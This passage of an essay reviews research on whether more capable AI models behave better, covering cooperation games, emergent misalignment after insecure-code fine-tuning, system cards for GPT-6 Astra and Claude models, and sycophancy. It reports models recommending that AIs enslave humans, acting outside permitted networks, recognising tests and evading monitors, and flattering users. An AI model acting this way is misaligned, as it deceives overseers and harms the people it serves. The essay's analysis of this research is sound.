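If models do carry this habit into real dealings, it would leave everyone worse off. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4os averaged 3,932 points and groups of four o1s averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its own points and took a share of what GPT-4o contributed.

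*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared pool, and could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason at length, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the original human experiment (18.3). The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and its copies ended up with slightly less than if they had all kept their tokens.

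However, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more as the researchers let it reason longer, rising from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, though the last figure comes from a single run. The Llama model explained one full contribution partly by saying that a bigger pot would raise its own payoff. With seven players and a pot that grows by 60 percent, a player gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so the explanation was wrong unless the others chose to reward it. Some of the older models' apparent kindness may therefore come from miscalculating their own payoffs.

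*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) supports that suspicion. In its "harmony game", cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does, so both kind and selfish players have reason to cooperate. Models without reasoning cooperated only about 60 percent of the time.

The reasoning models in the same work systematically cooperated in the harmony game, so they seem to understand the incentives better. In the prisoner's dilemma, their choices varied with the partner's reputation, strategy and emotion, but a far-sighted egoist would also consider how a partner plays.

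### Which way the trend runs

In the broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. The models were about equally good at auctions and other competitive games, but in games of cooperation their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

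As models improved, cooperation fell at OpenAI and rose at Google. Among OpenAI's "Mini" models, it fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o to 38 percent with GPT-4.1 and 6 percent with GPT-5. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8 percent in version 2.0 to 28 percent in version 2.5 and 57 percent in version 3. Whether smarter models appear kinder therefore depends on which company's models are studied.

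Within a generation, larger models tended to cooperate more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its larger models about 70 percent. This gap seems to support the argument, though part of it may come from the two groups having different partners. The larger models played only against fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates, while the small ones also played against one another and against habitual defectors like GPT-5 Nano.

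The last round is more informative than the averages. Affonso's standard game used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the models knew that it would last ten rounds. Cooperating in round ten can't earn any points later, so a player who does it against a cooperator either values the other player's points more than two thirds as much as its own or hasn't worked out that defecting scores more.

Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, compared with a typical 10 to 20 percent for people. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87 percent and stayed above 54 percent through round nine, then did not cooperate at all in round ten. Someone who saw only the first nine rounds might have thought the two models had similar characters.

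Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, though he can't rule out that it simply doesn't apply the reasoning about the last round. If he is right, two models of similar capability differ in the very trait that, according to the argument, comes with intelligence.

These results may also not describe stable traits. In Affonso's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 22 percent after its partner defected. But it contributed nearly everything in the game with rewards and punishments, and it cooperated every time when it played prisoner's dilemmas without reasoning in *The Memory Curse* (2026).

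That last work mainly found that models tend to cooperate less when they can recall more of the game's history, so here too a gain in one ability came with worse treatment of others. Earlier models show no steady trend either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as more cooperative than people and very forgiving, and the later Llama 3 as exploiting any opponent that didn't always cooperate.

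### Values that come in bundles

Researchers can also ask a model thousands of questions about which of two outcomes it prefers and check whether the answers are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that more capable models answered more consistently, as though they had more settled values. It also reports cases in which models valued themselves above some people.

Coherence is compatible with any values, as Petersen's consistent Caligula shows, but it matters for the argument because it makes goal preservation more plausible. A mind with consistent preferences has definite goals to protect, and may be harder to correct than one that contradicts itself from one question to the next.

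*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes coherent errors, like those of a clock that is always ten minutes slow, from incoherent ones, like those of a clock that is wrong by a different amount each time you look. It finds that as models get larger, their errors on easy questions become more coherent. Their errors on the hardest questions stay as incoherent as before or become more so, though that trend is noisy. A very capable model at the limit of its abilities might therefore do damage by mistake, without pursuing any wrong goal, and benevolence would not prevent it.

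In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a striking result about models' values, called "emergent misalignment". They trained GPT-4o further on examples in which it wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were malicious, including some that recommended that AIs enslave humans. This didn't happen when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it to teach a security class. The model had evidently generalized from the bad intention that the original examples implied.

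The likely explanation is that, in human writing, people who secretly sabotage a customer's software tend to be unpleasant in other ways too, so a model that learns to act like them also picks up their other traits. The effect is uneven, and where a model goes wrong depends partly on what it learned before the harmful training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on reading a question, measured before that training, helps predict how badly it will answer the question afterwards.

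Optimists can take some comfort from this. If bad traits tend to appear together, good ones probably do too, so teaching a model to be considerate in a few situations may make it considerate in many others. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

But the bundles tie good traits to one another, not to intelligence. Betley's model could still write code and hold a conversation after its values had worsened. Railton suggested that one couldn't easily remove the ethics from a highly capable system without damaging the rest, but a little narrow training came close to removing them that way. A defender could say that GPT-4o wasn't capable enough for the connection to hold. That is possible, but nobody could test it with the models that existed at the time.

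Models also seem to inherit a moral circle much like ours. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) asked 17 models about statements that favour humans over other animals. On average, they judged using animals for fur to be wrong 49 percent of the time and using them for meat only 28 percent of the time. One might expect this of models trained on the writings of people who mostly eat meat and don't wear fur. Newer and more capable models were not consistently more concerned about animals. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini ranked sixteenth of the 17 in how often it condemned such treatment, while DeepSeek's reasoning model condemned it somewhat more often than its non-reasoning version.

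### One developer at a time

Comparing models from different companies mixes the effects of capability with those of each company's training methods. Researchers can reduce this problem by following one company's models over time, using the system cards, or safety reports, that it publishes with them.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in realistic workplace tests, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior.

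Later that month, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Both findings can be true, because the two organisations tested different situations. A model could be more careful with a user's files but more reckless when the task is to break into something.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only the most serious flags halved, while the two milder kinds were almost exactly as common as before. It takes this as a sign that OpenAI suppressed the particular behaviors it tested for without addressing their cause. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a developer who sincerely tackled the worst behavior first would get the same figures. The post also reports that in UK AISI's simulations, Astra took malicious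 actions up to 12 percent of the time when it was unclear whether the rules allowed internet access.

Another post there, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra is much better than Sol in everyday use but frightening in a deeper sense, because it is good at recognising tests and evading the systems that monitor it. A picture of watching eyes may be enough to make some people pay for their coffee. Similarly, a model that can tell when it is being watched may do very well on tests that are weak evidence of how it acts elsewhere. This problem will probably grow with capability, since a more capable model should be better at telling when it is being watched.

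Counts of incidents are hard to compare as well. In August OpenAI described a UK AISI exercise that identified 19 events in which models acted outside the simulated networks they had permission to attack. Two involved Sol, and the rest involved models from another company. We can't say that Sol behaved better without knowing how many times each model ran and what it was able to do.

Anthropic's reports seem at first to show alignment declining. The company called Claude Opus 4.5 broadly well-aligned, with low rates of undesirable behavior. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic also rated the larger Claude Opus 4.8's risk as very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment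 properties, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the same risk rating.

These ratings measure risk, which depends on both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in a thousand, and its successor in one in two thousand. If the successor can do ten times as much damage each time, its expected harm is five times as great. Risk ratings can therefore rise while models' behavior improves. The blogger thezvi makes roughly this point in *Claude Opus 4.8*, saying that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster.

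The low ratings deserve some caution too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the ratings rely on behavioral measures of doubtful validity and on AI judges very similar to the model itself, and that the model may have detected it was being tested. The paper concludes that the evidence is weaker than the verdict suggests, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### Seat belts and engines

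Developers deliberately train models to behave well, so even perfect measurements of these models couldn't show how intelligence affects conduct. Cars have become both faster and safer since 1960, but they are safer because engineers added seat belts, not because they are faster. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to changes in training, from the composition of the training text to the grading in reinforcement learning. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of greater capability.

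When conduct gets worse, the cause is equally unclear. GPT-5 Nano might defect because it is smarter than its predecessors, or because OpenAI rewarded it mostly for solving problems with a single right answer. Developers also mostly release models they find acceptable, which would hide any tendency for more capable models to behave badly.

A better experiment would compare models that differ only in capability. A laboratory would train small, medium and large models on the same text, give them the same further training in useful skills, and leave out all training in good conduct. It would then put them in situations where they could gain by hurting somebody, nobody could retaliate, and nothing suggested a test. The researchers would record failed attempts to cause harm as well as successful ones, so that they didn't mistake a lack of skill for kindness.

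If the larger models treated others better, that would still not be enough. Larger models also learn more from their text, and most published writing disapproves of cruelty. So the laboratory would have to repeat the whole experiment with a second collection of text, in which writers treat cruelty to outsiders as normal. The three main views then make different predictions:

| View | Trained on ordinary writing | Trained on writing that accepts cruelty |
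|---|---|---|
| Intelligence brings benevolence | Larger models are kinder | Larger models are kinder |
| Models inherit the values in their text | Larger models are kinder | Larger models are crueller |
| Capability and conduct are unrelated | No trend | No trend |

Only data for the right-hand column can distinguish between the arguments from intelligence and inheritance. None of the studies above provides that data, but a few partly control for inheritance. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* compares two pairs of Qwen models, each pair built from the same base model, and finds large differences in how well they resist misuse. The models in each pair learned from the same text, so the further training must have made the difference.

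Ren and colleagues come closest to excluding the effect of training in good conduct, by repeating their comparison with 27 base models, which have had only pretraining. Sycophancy rose with capability among these models much as it did among the finished ones, with a correlation of −0.66 compared with −0.67. So developers' later training probably isn't the main reason that more capable models flatter more. Models that predict human writing better may do so simply because people often tell one another what they want to hear.
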